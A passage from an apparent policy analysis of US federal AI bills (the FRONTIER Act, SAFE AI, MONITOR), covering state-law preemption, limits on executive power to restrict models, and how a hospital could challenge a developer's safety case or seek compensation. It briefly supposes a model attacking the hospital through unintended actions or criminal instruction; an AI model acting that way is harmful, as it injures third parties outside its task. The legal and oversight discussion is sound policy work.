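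Criticism has already changed how the proposals handle preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill still barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would keep more protective state laws, as would MONITOR and SAFE AI. Keeping these laws gives critics a second decision-maker to turn to if the federal one is too friendly to developers or too busy.

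Some proposals focus on limiting the president's power. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. An override would add democratic control, but if Congress took weeks to vote, a mistaken order would already have done most of its damage to the developer.

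### What remains for the hospital

Nearly all of these rules give the hospital few ways to challenge a safety case. A developer usually gets reasons, a hearing and access to a court, while the hospital can only report an incident or try to persuade an official to act. In an American federal court, the hospital would have to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a general fear that criminals might use Larkfield's model would probably not be enough. By the time the injury is concrete, the hospital needs compensation more than a better safety case.

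The SAFE AI draft would help with compensation because it makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The hospital would have a claim if Larkfield's model attacked it without being instructed to. It is less clear that the hospital would have a claim if a criminal had instructed the model to attack, which is the danger Larkfield's safety case addresses.

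The hospital's best opportunity may come earlier, when an agency writes its standards. Khan notes that binding federal rules normally require public notice, a chance to comment and a reasoned basis for each change, and that OpenAI's blueprint omits this process. A hospital association could propose a rule that developers test their safeguards in every language they support, and the agency would have to respond to a serious comment or risk losing in court. If the agency adopted the rule, it would apply to every developer. This favours bills with binding standards, such as SAFE AI, over the revised FRONTIER Act, which has none. But nobody can catch a mistake in a particular set of logs by commenting on a general rule. The law would also have to let a recognised group file a specific objection to a safety case and require the regulator to answer it in writing before the release.
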